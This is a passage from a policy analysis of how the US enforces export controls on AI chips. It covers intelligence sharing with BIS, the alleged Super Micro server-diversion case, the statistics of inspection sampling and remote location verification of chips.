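- A licensing officer can refuse the application or attach conditions. Since the November 2026 rule, most such sales to Malaysia need a licence, so there is now an application to refuse. Kurland says BIS's enforcement staff contribute "derogatory information" from intelligence and other sources to these decisions.
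- A customs targeter needs a company name, an address or a date to put into the cargo system. "May intend to re-export" is enough to justify opening a box if the report also identifies the box.
- An investigator needs a lead that will produce evidence a court can see. Knowing where to look, agents can subpoena the seller's emails or the freight company's bookings and build the case from those. If prosecutors bring charges, they may also have to search the agencies' files for relevant classified material and ask the judge to protect it.

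Another way for BIS to act on secret information without revealing it is to send a company a letter stating that a particular sale needs a licence, as it did with Applied Materials in September 2020. The company then can't claim that it didn't know about the requirement. BIS can also send an officer to visit the buyer or nominate the buyer for the Entity List. Kurland says the "overwhelming majority" of nominations come from BIS's own enforcement analysts. But a nomination has no effect until the government adopts it, and BIS added nobody to the list in the first half of 2026.

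The results should then go back to the analysts. If customs officers open the crates and find 200 servers labelled as kitchen equipment, the broker's messages deserve more trust next time. If the servers are still running in Kuala Lumpur a year later, the analysts should review their reasoning and possibly remove a flag that is hurting an honest company. Without this feedback, an agency can go on issuing poor warnings for years, because every refused licence looks like a success even when the warning was wrong.

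Chung's account suggests that the weak point is the handover of intelligence to enforcers. He says BIS receives intelligence through individual reports sent by email, briefing folders, phone calls and assessments written after a violation. Teams investigating a particular company bring in intelligence staff, but they disband when the case ends. Speed matters because smugglers can rewrite a shipment's papers within days, as the Gatekeeper group allegedly did.

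### The bodies that join the two sides

The most direct channel is the Information Triage Unit, which advises BIS's licensing officers. Chung described it in September 2025 as short of resources and underused. BIS seems to want more people for this kind of work. According to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*, the bureau's 2027 budget request includes 57 new analysts in its Office of Enforcement Analysis and 290 new special agents.

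The unit's opinion carries particular weight because the Bureau of Industry and Security decides nearly all licence applications from files, without first visiting the buyer. The bureau's *Annual Report to Congress* records about 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025 and 54 pre-licence checks in the fiscal year that ended that September, or roughly one check for every 565 applications.

The Export Enforcement Coordination Center is part of the Department of Homeland Security. Its main job is "deconfliction", making sure that two agencies don't unknowingly investigate the same company or arrest each other's informant. Kurland said that more than 20 agencies took part and that BIS held one of the deputy director posts. The centre was supposed to improve enforcement more broadly, but Chung says it has been reduced to deconfliction. It can tell an agent that the FBI already has a file on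 the Malaysian buyer, but it would not normally go looking for the buyer.

The Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which the Justice and Commerce departments launched in February 2023, came closer to combining intelligence with investigation. Its tasks included using "all-source intelligence" to build cases and strengthening its links with the intelligence agencies, according to MeriTalk's *Justice, Commerce Security Leaders to Head New Tech Strike Force*. Agents and prosecutors worked together in 14 locations, with a joint group of analysts in Washington. By the end of 2024 it had 17 locations and had brought 26 criminal cases, the Bureau of Industry and Security reported. Those cases covered several technologies and countries, so they are limited evidence about AI chips in particular.

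Whether the strike force still operates is unclear. New York Law Journal's *In the Strike Zone*, written about two and a half years after the launch, predicted that the Trump administration would continue prosecuting export violations. But the Justice Department's budget request for 2027 doesn't mention the strike force, and neither does the main text of BIS's annual report for 2025. Peters (2026), the Commerce official in charge of export enforcement, also didn't name it when he described his priorities to Congress in February 2026. The two departments still bring joint cases, including the Super Micro prosecution, so the strike force may just have been renamed. The Washington analysts may also have dispersed, which would matter more.

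The president's September 2026 order on "super intelligence" led to a federal Super Intelligence Force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. A matching Justice Department task force will help it keep critical AI technologies from hostile actors, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists the task force's six duties, which include deconflicting cases and acting as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. None mentions export controls. Clayton has influence over what the agencies collect, so his group could make chip smuggling a higher priority, but the Justice Department task force may only add one more office for investigators to notify.

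These bodies also depend on the prosecutors who handle the resulting cases. The Justice Department section that supervises export-control prosecutions had 45 criminal prosecutors in mid-2024 and 27 when it submitted its 2027 budget, while its workload stayed at around 1,500 matters. The number of matters per prosecutor rose from about 33 to about 56, and more intelligence leads would increase it further.

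### The Soviet shopping list

Western governments faced a similar problem during the Cold War. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to agree which goods to keep from the Soviet bloc. Chung cites it as an example of quiet cooperation through intelligence and diplomatic channels. But CoCom had no police, so each member enforced the list itself. In 1985, a former employee of a Japanese trading company told CoCom that Toshiba Machine had sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making submarine propellers. The Japanese trade ministry initially accepted Toshiba Machine's denial, and the authorities acted in 1987 after American pressure.

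The most valuable intelligence of the period came from Vladimir Vetrov, who worked in the section of the KGB (the Soviet security service) that collected Western science and technology. In 1981 and early 1982 he gave French counter-intelligence about 4,000 documents, and the French, who called him Farewell, shared them with Washington. The documents showed how a Soviet commission compiled requests from the ministries that made weapons into a list, divided the items among the intelligence services and recorded how useful each acquisition had been.

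With such a list, enforcers could look for particular goods and particular officers, and they learned which technologies Soviet industry couldn't make for itself. Gus Weiss, a White House adviser who worked on the material, later wrote that it identified more than 200 KGB technology officers abroad and that the CIA used it to pass defective designs and parts to Soviet buyers. The CIA also set up a centre to study technology transfer, and in 1985 the US government published an unclassified account of the Soviet programme that companies could read. By then the Soviet authorities had executed Vetrov for treason.

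A Chinese equivalent would probably be less useful for AI chips, because hundreds of Chinese companies and universities want the same few Nvidia models, which are easy to guess. The commission's list was valuable because one body planned the whole effort, whereas the purchases in the chip cases look mostly commercial. A list would be more useful for chip-making, because a factory may depend on an obscure valve or a particular grade of chemical, and foreign officials can't easily guess which one it is short of. If the Ministry of State Security does run a team that helps companies obtain chips, its list of trusted middlemen would also be very useful, because middlemen change their company names much more easily than their contacts.

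### Ten officers inside BIS

Chung's main proposal is to place about ten intelligence staff alongside BIS's enforcement officers. They would come from teams already working on computing power and smuggling at the CIA, the NSA, the Treasury's financial intelligence office and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images. He argues that agreements between the agencies would be enough, without a new law or budget. The staff would map smuggling routes and track suspected Chinese buyers continuously, so that BIS could act before a shipment instead of investigating it afterwards.

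Chung would also use the group to enlarge the Unverified List, which names foreign firms whose legitimacy BIS has been unable to confirm in a check. Exporters can't use licence exceptions for a company on the list and must obtain a signed statement from it. He wants BIS to add companies when intelligence connects them to the Chinese government, without waiting for a failed check. This could catch a front company early. But many ordinary Chinese firms have some government connection, so the list would become much less informative unless analysts also had evidence of diversion.

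Ten people could not do everything in the plan. Chung wants the Export Enforcement Coordination Center to house targeting teams, a vetting unit and a group for collection and analysis that works with the government's AI testing centre. Dividing ten officers among those tasks would leave two or three on each. If the ten did nothing but review every licence application that BIS received in 2025, each would have about 12 to read every working day. The group makes sense as a small team that works on a few dozen suspicious networks and can get answers from its home agencies the same week. Kurland describes a narrower joint project, Project Cherry Bomb, which BIS led with the Defense Department and which concentrated on Iranian drones.

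The precedent Chung cites suggests that more would eventually be needed. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Treasury learned to find and disrupt terrorist finance instead of reacting to it, and Congress gave it a permanent intelligence office to do this.

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House announced on 23 July 2025, had already recommended stronger enforcement, together with the intelligence agencies, where advanced American computing hardware is at high risk of diversion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Goes All in on Export Controls and Enforcement* (2025). Chung complained that the plan didn't explain how to do this.

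The public record since then is mostly about BIS itself. Congress gave it more money, and Peters promised more staff and better data analysis while admitting that his resources were "spread thin". He didn't mention the intelligence agencies in his prepared testimony, seven months after the plan, and Tang and Tran were still asking that month what role the agencies should have. Neither BIS's annual report nor the published descriptions of the new task forces mention a group like Chung's. This is only weak evidence that the group doesn't exist, because the government might keep ten seconded officers secret. It is better evidence that the cooperation hasn't become a large or permanent part of BIS, because that would need money and offices that Congress would have to approve.

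### Objections to the joint team

Chung considers several objections himself. The first concerns the long-standing American rule against spying to help companies. Finding out who will receive a shipment of H200s enforces a law, so it shouldn't break the rule. Deciding whom to tell can be harder. If the team learns that a Japanese rival of Applied Materials is quietly supplying SMIC, American diplomats can raise it with Tokyo, but telling Applied Materials would give the company commercial information about a competitor. Warning Nvidia that a customer is a front is easier to justify, particularly if every other server supplier receives the same warning. Chung wants clearer legal guidance because uncertainty makes the agencies cautious, and the guidance would have to settle cases like these.

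Companies worry that information they give BIS will end up with intelligence agencies. BIS relies on firms to report their own violations, so it would suffer if they stopped. Chung suggests keeping companies' compliance reports away from the staff who work with intelligence and having inspectors general check the separation. This would protect companies but lose some of the strongest leads, which come from combining a seller's records with secret information. A workable compromise might let the joint team search the reports for a named buyer or serial number but not browse them.

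Voluntary disclosures to the Justice Department's National Security Division rose by 50% in 2024 and another 67% in 2025. These increases came before any known intelligence presence inside BIS, so companies might still react badly to one. Powers (2026) reports in *Mind the Gap* that Commerce is already engaging less with industry as it concentrates on enforcement. Foreign customers may be even more sensitive than companies. Tang and Tran warn that heavier monitoring conditions raise counterintelligence fears in the buyer's country and give it a reason to rely on its own chips.

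The shortage of secure offices could decide whether the team succeeds. Staff can read highly classified material only in approved rooms on approved computers, and BIS has too few of both. Chung would borrow space from the director of national intelligence. The seconded officers could then start quickly, but their BIS colleagues would have to travel to them or keep reading the same reduced summaries. The proposal costs less than a permanent office partly because it puts off paying for the secure space at BIS that would make the team effective.

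Commerce also has a duty to promote American exports, and Chung blames this conflict for stalling stricter measures. He hopes better intelligence will ease the conflict by letting BIS restrict specific networks instead of whole countries. This could help when officials disagree about the facts, but it won't help much when they disagree only about what trade is worth. For example, a better report on one Bangkok company probably wouldn't have reversed the government's repeated decisions not to control chip shipments to Thailand. Officials can also disagree about the evidence on a single person, as they reportedly did over whether Chinese intelligence had recruited an executive of Megaspeed, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

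Chip smuggling competes with other work for scarce staff. Few analysts understand both data centres and Chinese company records, and Chung notes that the NSA already struggles to find AI specialists. Recent priorities have also shifted towards cartels. The Justice Department's budget describes a new authority to intercept communications about drugs and international cartels, and a sharp rise in 2025 in requests to search classified files for cartel cases. Those searches use some of the same lawyers and intelligence staff that a chip case would need. Although the agencies have tens of thousands of employees, losing their ten best people on Chinese chip smuggling may leave them with few others who know the subject.

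## Inspecting data centres and counting chips

If an intelligence report warns that 200 servers may have left Kuala Lumpur for China, the obvious check is to visit the building where they should be and look for them. Most of BIS's end-use checks are visits of this kind, made after delivery. In the largest American chip prosecution, the accused allegedly set up non-working servers for two inspections, one by the manufacturer and one by BIS.

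### From choosing a site to filing a report

BIS can visit only a small share of buyers, so it starts with the riskiest. The intelligence report would be reason enough to visit the Kuala Lumpur buyer. A sudden rise in orders or an evasive answer to a seller's question might also justify a visit. BIS should also check some buyers at random, as in customs work.

American officers need the company's consent to enter the Malaysian building and, in practice, the host government's. Some governments send an official along. Under a policy in place since October 2022, BIS can move to put a company on the Unverified List if its host government prevents a check for 60 days, and on the Entity List after another 60 days.

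Avellar and Grunewald say that before the visit, the company should send its licence, its end-use statement, an inventory with serial numbers, a plan of the racks and the logs of the chips' arrival, and name everyone who will accompany the inspectors. The inspectors need to know what should be in the building, and BIS's files are a poor guide because they record total shipments rather than current stock. US rules don't generally require buyers to keep inventory logs. An exception is the small group of data centres that BIS approves in advance as "validated end users", which must keep logs and report twice a year.

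On arrival, the inspectors check the people they meet against the names and credentials they received. They then choose serial numbers at random from the list and ask to see those machines. If they chose machines from the racks instead, they would not notice a missing server.

Inspectors also have to check that the machines work. A running server draws power, gives off heat and responds to commands. The best test uses a secret key built into the chip, which a working chip can use to prove its identity, something a sticker can't do. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first and using the slower cryptographic test for confirmation.

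Finally, the inspectors photograph the equipment, record the time and place, and write a report giving the serial numbers, any discrepancies and the company's explanations. BIS can use a bad result to refuse later licences, add the company to a restricted-party list or open an investigation.

### 2,107 servers in three warehouses

In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three men connected with Super Micro: Wally Liaw, a co-founder and senior vice-president; Steven Chang, who managed sales in Taiwan; and Willy Sun, a contractor whom they called a "fixer". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that servers assembled in the United States went to Super Micro's buildings in Taiwan and then to an unnamed company in Southeast Asia, "Company-1", and that a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked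 boxes for China. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

The Diffusion Rule was due to take full effect that May. According to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*, Liaw texted a Company-1 executive in January, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" In March the executive sent him an article about chip smugglers and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally." Liaw allegedly reassured him and kept asking about orders.

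Super Micro's export-control programme dated from an earlier case, in which the company pleaded guilty in 2006 to exporting computer equipment that had reached Iran through a distributor in Dubai. Its compliance staff questioned Company-1's purchases, but the defendants allegedly got around them by pressing some of them to release shipments and using encrypted apps to agree on false answers, according to CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*. For the audit in late 2024, Chang allegedly found a "friendly" auditor among Super Micro's employees and helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-centre space, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

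The August 2025 audit was supposed to be stricter. Prosecutors say the real servers had already gone to China and that the defendants filled Company-1's warehouses with "dummy" servers, non-working replicas in Super Micro's boxes. Sun's plan allowed for about 100 workers, forklift operators, meals and a 20-seat bus between the hotel and the warehouse. Afterwards he told Liaw that the audit had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw replied "That's spectacular!" and placed new orders within days.

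The count of 2,107 servers should have raised a question even if every unit had been real. By the earlier estimate, Company-1's $2.5 billion of orders came to between 5,600 and 11,000 servers, so the count covered about a fifth to two-fifths of them. Some purchases may have come after August, and the audit may have covered only certain orders. But the $510 million of servers that allegedly left in those few weeks of spring would alone amount to about 1,100 to 2,200 machines. An auditor with the full sales ledger could have asked where the rest were.

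BIS sent its own officer in December 2025. EconoTimes reports that on 18 December, the day before the visit, a surveillance camera filmed Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. Sun allegedly introduced himself to the officer as "Michael" from Company-1's law firm and answered questions.

The officer's conclusion is not public. Charles Liang, Super Micro's chief executive, wrote that the scheme had deceived federal authorities as well as his compliance team (Liang (2026), in *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang*). But BIS was already suspicious, having asked for a hold on shipments to Company-1 in August, and prosecutors filed the indictment less than three months after the visit. Even if the replicas fooled the officer, the visit gave prosecutors an alleged false statement to a federal official, and the preparations for the visit were on film.

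The Indian Express reports that Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts: conspiring to break export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement 12 November, but the plea was already in the news in October. The agreement requires him to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask for it. He is under home detention in New York, and the court will sentence him on 8 September 2027.

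Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is free on a $5 million bond. Tom's Hardware reported a trial date of 2 November 2026, but he is now due in court on 3 May 2027. Sun's guilty plea doesn't prove the case against Liaw, though Sun could be an important witness. Chang has not appeared in court, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Super Micro is not a defendant. Fortune (2026) reported that an independent investigation led by the company's board found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme, but that the company gave few details of the findings.

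The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, calls the prosecution a major success for federal law enforcement (FDD (2026)). The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* describes the export controls behind it as "a polite fiction". Investigators seem to have worked quickly once they had a suspect, but by then the sales had been going on for well over a year, and no inspection had recovered the servers.

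### What would have exposed the replicas

Avellar and Grunewald draw three precautions from the case. Inspectors should check credentials against a list they received in advance, examine labels for signs of tampering and physically test whether equipment works. The physical test is the most important, because better stickers and a better-briefed impostor could defeat the other two.

That test is hard to run in a warehouse because boxed servers have no power or network connection. A customer can plausibly say for a few weeks that it hasn't installed them yet, but that excuse is much less plausible when it has thousands of expensive machines in boxes and is ordering more. Inspectors could open a random selection of boxes and test those servers somewhere with a suitable power supply. They could also treat the check as incomplete, and hold further shipments, until the machines are running in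 a data centre.

How much notice to give is harder to decide. A company needs some warning to collect its inventory and arrange access, but warning also gives an evader time to prepare, which Sun's workforce needed. Inspectors can ask for the full list of serial numbers early and wait until they arrive to reveal which machines they will check and, if possible, which warehouse they have chosen. They should also get a list from the manufacturer, because the company can leave diverted machines off its own.

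### How many chips to check

An inspector who wants to know whether chips are missing doesn't have to count all of them. Suppose that 5% of the chips on the list have gone. A randomly chosen chip is then present 95% of the time. The chance that *n* randomly chosen chips are all present is about 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of finding at least one gap is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

For 59 chips this comes to 1 − 0.0485, or about 95%. The size of the site hardly matters, so 59 checks are enough whether it holds 2,000 chips or 100,000. If 10% of the chips are missing, 29 checks give the same assurance, but if only 1% are missing, the inspector needs 299.

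An inspector can therefore find every chip in the sample and still miss a good deal of smuggling. If all 59 sampled chips turn up at a site with 100,000, the inspector can be fairly confident that fewer than 5,000 are missing, but 4,000 might be.

The draws must also be independent. AI servers commonly hold eight chips, and smugglers usually take whole servers, so an inspector who saves time by checking all eight chips in each of eight servers has effectively made only eight draws, not 64. The chance of finding a gap is then 1 − 0.95⁸, about 34%.

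All of this assumes that a missing chip looks missing. Suppose the site has put a replica in every gap, and the inspector's test recognises a replica with probability *d*. The chance of catching one on each draw falls from 0.05 to 0.05 × *d*, and the chance of catching at least one in 59 becomes

1 − (1 − 0.05*d*)⁵⁹.

If the inspector notices one replica in five, the chance of detection is about 45%. If the inspector only reads stickers and the stickers are convincing, *d* is zero and so is the chance of detection, however many chips are sampled. In the Super Micro case the alleged share of replicas was close to 100%, so properly switching on one random server would almost certainly have been enough to detect them. Inspectors who are short of time should test fewer machines thoroughly.

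### Visits, auditors, cameras and returned chips

Avellar and Grunewald rate four ways of confirming where chips are after export.

| Method | Effectiveness | Maturity | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Established | Invasive |
| Remote inspection with fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively established | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Live video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively established | Relatively invasive |
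| Short-notice return of randomly chosen chips | High | Novel | Relatively invasive |

The "high" rating for on-site inspection depends on who does it and how. A BIS officer can report straight to investigators, and lying to the officer can be a crime. A manufacturer's auditor has leverage because the customer wants more servers, but the manufacturer also wants to sell them, and its executives may interfere. The manufacturer still learns something when a customer obstructs a visit, as Megaspeed did with Nvidia.

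Independent auditors could visit many more sites than BIS's own officers, once BIS had a system for accrediting them. If data centres pick and pay their own auditors, auditors with a reputation for leniency will get more business, so BIS would do better to assign auditors itself and repeat some of their visits.

Inspecting by video is cheaper than visiting in person. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, already watches some of that material through cameras housed in containers that reveal tampering. Avellar and Grunewald worry mainly that AI could generate a false live feed. They suggest using cameras that cryptographically sign their footage and placing them in view of one another. When an employee carries the camera through the site, the auditor can ask them to do something unscripted, such as hold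 up a code or open a particular rack.

These measures would authenticate the film, but genuine film of replicas would still pass. The hair dryer trick would probably also have fooled an auditor watching by video, unless the auditor asked someone to open a server and turn it on. Fixed cameras could at least record servers leaving.

For short-notice returns, BIS would pick serial numbers at random from a central registry and give each owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to an American embassy or consulate by an established courier. Staff would check the chip and send it back, and the owner could borrow one from a reserve stock in the meantime. Avellar and Grunewald argue that the burden would be small because data centres already replace faulty chips. In one American fleet of 1,056 A100s and H100s, technicians replaced about 0.45% of the chips a year.

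That argument holds if BIS spreads its requests thinly. Asking one site with 2,000 chips for 59 of them would require more than six times a normal year's replacements at once. But 59 requests spread across a whole country would be a small burden, and would almost certainly reveal that chips were missing if 5% of those registered had left.

A smuggler who still controls the chip could also bring it back within the 48-hour deadline. Shenzhen is a few hours' flight from Kuala Lumpur, although the chip would have to cross two borders. A smuggler who has sold it to somebody in China would struggle, and more so with each request. The "high" rating is therefore reasonable for chips that have changed hands but generous for a Chinese company that smuggles chips itself. The method would also need a registry that doesn't exist, and embassy staff who can recognise a genuine chip with another chip's serial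 number on it.

### BIS's officers and budget

BIS was a small agency when the chip controls began and is still small for what it has to do. In 2024 it had roughly 150 criminal investigators, most of them in the United States, and around a dozen export control officers abroad. It completed more than a thousand end-use checks in a typical year, but these covered every kind of controlled goods, from aircraft parts to chemicals, and only a minority were on AI servers.

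If the officers abroad did all the checks, each would complete one about every three working days, including travel and paperwork. BIS also sends agents from the United States, but even with their help there is little time to pick 59 servers from a list and switch them on.

BIS's budget is growing quickly. The Next Web reports a 23% rise for the 2026 fiscal year. If that rise is the extra $44 million for export enforcement, the total would go from about $191 million to about $235 million. For 2027 the administration asked for $450 million, nearly twice as much. Avellar and Grunewald judge that even this would not fully close the gap between BIS's resources and its work, and they also blame outdated technology.

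The planned recruitment would help inspections only indirectly. The 2027 budget request covers 290 special agents, about twice the 2024 number, but agents mostly build cases in the United States. One more officer in Southeast Asia might add 80 or 90 visits a year, in a region that includes four of the five countries BIS singled out in November. Posting that officer would require the host government's agreement as well as money.

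### Licensed chips inside China

BIS has visited Chinese buyers for decades, but only with Beijing's permission. Under a 2004 understanding, China's commerce ministry arranges the visits and its officials attend. When the ministry stopped cooperating for long periods, BIS could not make visits. The 60-day policy of October 2022 gave Beijing a reason to cooperate, since its delays could now put Chinese companies on the Entity List. Visits resumed, and within a year BIS had taken about 50 Chinese companies off the Unverified List after completing checks on them.

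That leverage depends on Chinese companies wanting American goods and on Beijing wanting them to have the goods. Both were true of most products in 2022. The threat is weaker for Nvidia's H200 because Beijing is pressing companies to buy domestic chips.

For H200s licensed under the January 2026 policy, the most reliable check is the laboratory test before export, which can confirm that the chips are within the performance limits but not where they will be in a year. After delivery, BIS relies on the buyer's assurances and whatever visits the ministry allows. It has not announced a visit to any licensed H200s in China.

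Such a visit would have most of the weaknesses of the one in December 2025. The ministry would know the date in advance, and the officer could hardly insist on visiting a second building unannounced. BIS would still benefit from recording every licensed chip's serial number before export. If a machine from a licensed batch later turned up at a military university such as the one in Xi'an, a photograph of its label might identify the buyer it came from.

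### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Inspectors can count declared material accurately and still miss a secret programme, as the IAEA did in Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors visited about twice a year, counted the uranium fuel that Iraq had declared at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, and found it in order. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on enriching uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings on the same site that the routine inspections didn't cover.

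After the war, a Security Council resolution gave inspectors much wider powers, and governments gave them satellite images and information from a defector. In June 1991 the inspectors photographed lorries carrying enrichment equipment away from a military base while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Avellar and Grunewald attribute the earlier failure partly to the agency's reliance on mechanical checks of individual facilities. The agency later began to assess each country as a whole, using everything it knew about the country's nuclear capabilities.

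A chip buyer could exploit the same weakness without any replicas. Suppose a company declares one data centre with 500 servers, all genuine and running, but has secretly sent 5,000 others to China. Inspectors would find nothing wrong at the declared site. To find the other servers, BIS needs other information, such as sales records that add up to 5,500, a power connection too small for that many machines, or a report from a warehouse worker who noticed the boxes leaving.

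Chip inspectors have one advantage that the IAEA lacked in Iraq. Nvidia can know the serial number of every chip it has sold, including any that a buyer hides, whereas nobody outside Iraq had a list of the uranium that Iraq was hiding. Chips usually become harder to trace with each resale. Avellar and Grunewald's registry would track later owners, but it would depend on foreign resellers reporting their sales, and smugglers among them would have a strong incentive not to.

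## Checking a chip's location remotely

A chip that is switched on can answer a message over the internet, and the time it takes to answer limits how far it can be from the sender. Avellar and Grunewald call this check delay-based location verification. Of the methods they compare, it is the only one that they rate as highly effective and that needs no access to the site.

### What a fast reply proves

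The verifier needs a trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server. The server sends the chip a challenge, a random number that nobody could have predicted. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds and sends the result back. The signature shows which chip answered, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains, and the server's clock shows how long the answer took. Since no signal outruns light, that time sets an upper limit on the distance:

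distance ≤ signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the signal travelling out and back. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. Suppose a landmark server in Singapore receives a reply 4 milliseconds after sending its challenge. Ignoring processing time, the signal can have travelled at most 800 km in total, so the chip is within 400 km. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, about 310 km away, but not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least about 26 milliseconds. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, a 4-millisecond reply would have to come from within 600 km.

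Processing time is the time the chip spends signing. The verifier should subtract only the shortest time the chip could need. If it subtracts 1 millisecond and the chip takes only 0.2, the calculated maximum distance will be 80 km too short, because each millisecond of error shifts the result by about 100 km.

A slow reply proves much less, because the message may have taken an indirect cable route or waited behind other traffic. A reply after 40 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 4,000 km of Singapore, a range that includes both Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen. Ordinary congestion only adds time, so the verifier should repeat the test and keep the fastest result. If a hundred attempts never produce a reply in less than 26 milliseconds from a chip that is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur, the verifier has reason to ask the owner for an explanation, though a badly configured network could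 be the cause.

Using several servers can narrow the area. If the same chip also answers a server in Bangkok within 13 milliseconds, it is within 1,300 km of Bangkok. Singapore is more than 1,400 km from Bangkok, so the two replies rule out Singapore and leave mainly peninsular Malaysia. This method is far less precise than satellite navigation, but enforcing an export rule usually requires knowing only the country.

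The accuracy of these checks depends heavily on the chip's network connection. *5G CATS* (2026) proposes running them over mobile networks. Honest replies on ordinary 5G took between 27 and 57 milliseconds, too slow to tell Malaysia from southern China. A faster 5G service cut the variation to 2.6 milliseconds in simulation. Data centres normally have fibre connections, which avoid most of this problem.

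The same paper warns about false alarms. If the verifier sets its limit so that 99.9% of honest replies pass, one honest reply in a thousand still fails. A data centre with 2,000 chips, each checked once a day, would produce about two false alarms daily. A single failure should therefore lead to another test, and only repeated failures should lead to a phone call or an inspection.

### Prototypes and prices

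Modern AI chips already have most of what the method needs, because cloud customers want proof that they are using a genuine chip. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version has worked on Nvidia's H100. A fuller system would need a firmware update, secure storage for each chip's key and a network of landmark servers.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimates that a software-only scheme would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald estimate under $1 million for the firmware, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The difference probably depends on how many servers the scheme has. Both estimates come from IAPS, which favours the idea, but they would have to be badly wrong for cost to be a serious obstacle, since $12.5 million buys about 44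 H100 servers at the price in the Earthmade order.

The government's share of the cost would also be modest. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that carrying out the House version of the chip-tracking bill would cost about $12 million between 2026 and 2031, if Congress provides the money.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced its own monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. A customer signs up and installs a small program on its servers, which sends data on the chips' temperature, power use, faults and workload to Nvidia's cloud service. The customer sees the results on a dashboard. The program is free, its source code is public, and it can't change the machine's settings, according to Nvidia.

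Fleet Intelligence can also check that a chip is genuine. The chip signs a set of measurements, and an Nvidia server compares them with the expected values, daily or on request. Only Blackwell chips, such as the B200 and B300, and the newer Vera Rubin chips support this check. Fleet Intelligence can monitor the H100 and H200, the chips in most of the American smuggling cases, but its reports on them are easier to doubt without the signed check.

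According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would help against smuggling. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the location estimate is based partly on communication delays. Nvidia's May announcement explained the signed checks in some detail but did not mention timing, so outsiders have little basis for judging how well the estimate would work against a dishonest customer.

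At first the tool was optional. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, concluded that it was unlikely to work as an anti-smuggling control because operators could decline to use it. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (young cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States must use the tool to prove the identity and location of their chips in BIS audits.

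Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That may be only slightly more than one suspect customer ordered. By the earlier estimate, Company-1, the buyer in the Super Micro case, ordered 5,600 to 11,000 servers, or roughly 45,000 to 88,000 chips at eight per server. The new requirement also leaves out buyers that aren't cloud companies, such as the Indian pharmaceutical firm that shipped Nvidia servers to Russia.

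### Chips that never answer

Fleet Intelligence and landmark servers can check a chip's location only after somebody installs the chip, switches it on and connects it to a network. Much of the smuggling in the American cases happened before that point. Some legitimate data centres also keep their machines off the internet.

The most useful output may therefore be a list of chips that have not reported. If a neocloud bought 500 servers and 300 have answered after six months, Nvidia or BIS can ask about the other 200. The replicas in the Super Micro case could not have signed a reply. Buyers would need a deadline for installing their servers, and whoever keeps the list would need sales records from both Nvidia and the server makers.

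The result also depends on who runs the landmark servers and how well the chip protects its key. If the key is stolen or leaked, a valid signature no longer shows which device sent it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that stronger physical protection for the key would make location checks much more trustworthy than on existing chips. A determined evader can also distort the timing, so even a good result is evidence to weigh with other records.

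Avellar and Grunewald propose reducing these risks by registering each chip to a particular site and putting more landmark servers near countries where diversion is likely. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* rightly notes that a large data centre would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. Small buyers would find it easier to evade the checks, but they matter less. Location checks also can't show whether a Chinese tenant is using a chip that is in the right building.

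### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster sponsored a House version. As introduced in the Senate, it would have given exporters 180 days to equip controlled chips with location verification, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. It would also have required them to tell the Commerce Department if a chip was diverted, tampered with or found somewhere other than its licensed location.

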